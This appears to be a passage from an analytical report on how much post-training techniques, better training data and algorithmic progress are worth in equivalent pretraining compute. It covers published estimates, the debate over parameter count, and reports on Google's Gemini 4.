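The IFEval figure is so large because the bigger model scored only 1.1 points higher than the smaller one. If it had scored 2.2 points higher, the figure would be about 39. When scores stop rising with compute, the formula gives no finite answer.

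The compute equivalent of a gain also depends on the starting model size. Scores on MATH rose faster between 8 and 70 billion parameters than between 70 and 405 billion. At the faster rate, the same 9-point gain is worth only about 3.4 times the compute.

### Fine-tuning and other additions after pretraining

Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to published results on what they call post-training enhancements. These include prompting and ways of choosing among several answers, as well as further training. The table shows a selection:

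| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of producing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's instruction tuning and RLHF | over 3,900 on instruction-following, over 130 on some other language tests, none on many | 0.31% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific and mathematical text | about 5 on science and engineering tests, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
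| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Toolformer, fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | over 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about time | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, and lower elsewhere | none | 5 to 50 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |

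Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. Flan-PaLM's instruction tuning used under half a percent. InstructGPT's share may be higher than the table lists, since OpenAI's own figures for its largest model come to 1.6%. Even so, a developer would have needed more compute to get comparable gains in instruction-following through pretraining.

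Many of the gains are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had to compare models that others had tested. Toolformer has 6.7 billion parameters and beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute, so they estimated its gain at more than 20-fold.

But their definition assumes that developers divide compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, and GPT-3 was trained on too few tokens for its size. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' loss law, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would have reached GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute. On that basis, the lower bound on Toolformer's gain is about 7.

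A large compute-equivalent gain also doesn't show that a model has acquired a new ability, because the measure counts changes that only draw out abilities the model already has. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, was worth more than 26 times the compute on SuperGLUE. Each estimate also covers only one kind of task, whereas extra pretraining usually helps with many, so a gain of 20 in mathematics is less useful overall than 20 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but consider the estimates informative as a group.

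### Better text

Some experiments on pretraining data measure compute savings directly. DoReMi's data mixture reduced the number of training steps needed by a factor of about 2.7, and the mixture from *Data Mixing Laws* reduced it by a factor of about 1.5. In both cases the models compared differed only in their data mixture, so these figures are fairly easy to interpret.

Claims of larger savings usually compare models from different developers, whose training methods also differ. For example, the longer DataComp-LM run nearly matched Llama 3 8B with less than a sixth of the compute. The shorter run used about a seventh as many tokens as Llama 2 7B and scored higher on MMLU but lower on the average of 53 tests. Switching from Llama 2's recipe to DataComp-LM's was therefore worth more than 7 times the compute on MMLU, but less than that on the 53-test average.

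### Efficiency over time

Instead of measuring one change at a time, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how quickly pretraining as a whole became more efficient. They drew on a collection of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with losses measured on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. They then fitted a version of the loss law in which each training token is worth more every year:

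effective D = D × exp(b × (year − reference year))

Here b is the yearly rate of improvement, and the formula for effective parameters has the same form. Compute depends on the product of parameters and tokens, so if effective parameters and effective tokens each doubled every 16 months (a made-up rate), effective compute would double every 8 months.

In the fitted law, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold drop each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over roughly the whole period, better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient, while the compute used for training grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 60% of the combined growth.

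"Algorithms" here covers anything that improved pretraining over the years, including architecture and data quality, and the yearly trend cannot separate them. Ho and colleagues left out post-training. They also found that statistical models in which the scaling exponents vary fit the data almost as well as those in which the effective amounts of data and parameters vary, so their data don't settle whether an improvement is worth the same factor in compute at every scale.

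Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training models with up to 29 million parameters. They compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimate a ratio of about 77 at the amounts of compute used in 2017.

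Most other changes brought small gains that did not depend on scale. Each change to the optimizer, the position encoding and similar components was worth less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for replacing the LSTM, gives a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Multiplying the figures in Davidson and colleagues' table could exaggerate their combined effect in the same way.

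Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold total gain. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between parameters and tokens, following Hoffmann and colleagues, contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

Data quality may still have contributed substantially. Gundlach and colleagues found published estimates of up to a factor of 3 for better data selection, but considered them too uncertain to include. If data selection was worth the full factor of 3, the two changes' share would fall to about 78%. The extrapolation is also very long, from tiny models to the largest of 2023, so a small error in a fitted exponent would change the total greatly.

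The transformer's advantage grows with compute even without new inventions, so part of what Ho and colleagues measured as yearly progress may come from growing compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Whitfill's argument that correcting for the link between compute and efficiency could cut the historical estimate about tenfold. The advantage of better text may also grow with compute, since Ardalani and colleagues found that changing the text can alter the slope of the loss law.

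Two statistical studies from 2026 do not separate the contributions of data, post-training and architecture. Mertens and colleagues separated progress shared by all developers from each company's own methods, but each category combines all three contributions. Zhang and colleagues found that the best post-trained scores at a given compute were stable on four of six tests, but did not examine which training choices produced them. They also found that base models often scored lower than others trained with less compute, while the best post-trained scores rose more steadily. A slope estimated from a few base models can therefore give a badly wrong compute-equivalent gain.

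### The argument over parameter count

There is a strong case that changes in training explain more of the recent progress than parameter count does. Llama 3.3 70B beat Llama 3.1 405B on MATH and IFEval. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the best mathematics scores rose steeply even among models of a fixed size, so growth in parameters cannot explain that rise. Some of these changes also took little compute, including the further training that led contractors to prefer a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the full-sized GPT-3.

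The best reply is that parameter count is the wrong measure of scale, because training on more tokens takes more compute without adding parameters. The usual compute figure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the models that write or rate training data, and the experiments behind a recipe, such as the more than 1,000 that led to the OpenThoughts dataset. A developer with less compute could not have run as many experiments and might have ended up with a worse recipe.

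According to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, algorithms have become more efficient while compute was growing, and better algorithms seem likely to encourage developers to use more compute. If so, efficiency and scale will keep rising together, and their effects will remain hard to separate.

*Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that in July 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro was worse at coding than Google wanted, and that changing its training data had brought disappointing results. Google then moved on to Gemini 4, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called "our most ambitious pre-training run yet". The first Gemini 4 model, Argon, scored 53 on an independent index of AI capability, compared with 30 for Google's previous model above its smaller Flash class (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

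Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research by AI, though AI was automating some parts of it. This supports the reply only in general terms, because "more compute" could mean a larger final run, more experiments or longer reinforcement learning.

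A month later, DeepMind's new head gave another explanation for Gemini's recovery. DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that he credited recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Google had released more Gemini 4 models by then, so the two explanations may partly describe different models. Even if the second explanation is right, running AI systems as researchers uses compute beyond that of the final training run.

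According to 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, Pichai said in an interview that Google's cloud business gives up short-term revenue because compute is scarce and frontier AI development needs enough of it. But he also said that some scarcity helps researchers by pushing them to find more efficient algorithms, which suggests that more compute does not guarantee better training methods.

Counting the compute used for research weakens the case for training changes, but how much depends on who runs the experiments and how often they use the result. Suppose a new recipe makes a final run of 100 units of compute as good as a run of 1,000 units with the old recipe, a compute-equivalent gain of 10. If finding the recipe took 300 units of experiments, the developer has used 400 units in all, so the real saving on the first model is a factor of 2.5. After ten such models, the developer has used 1,300 units instead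 of 10,000, a factor of 7.7. Another developer who copies the published recipe runs none of the experiments and gets the full factor of 10 from the first model.
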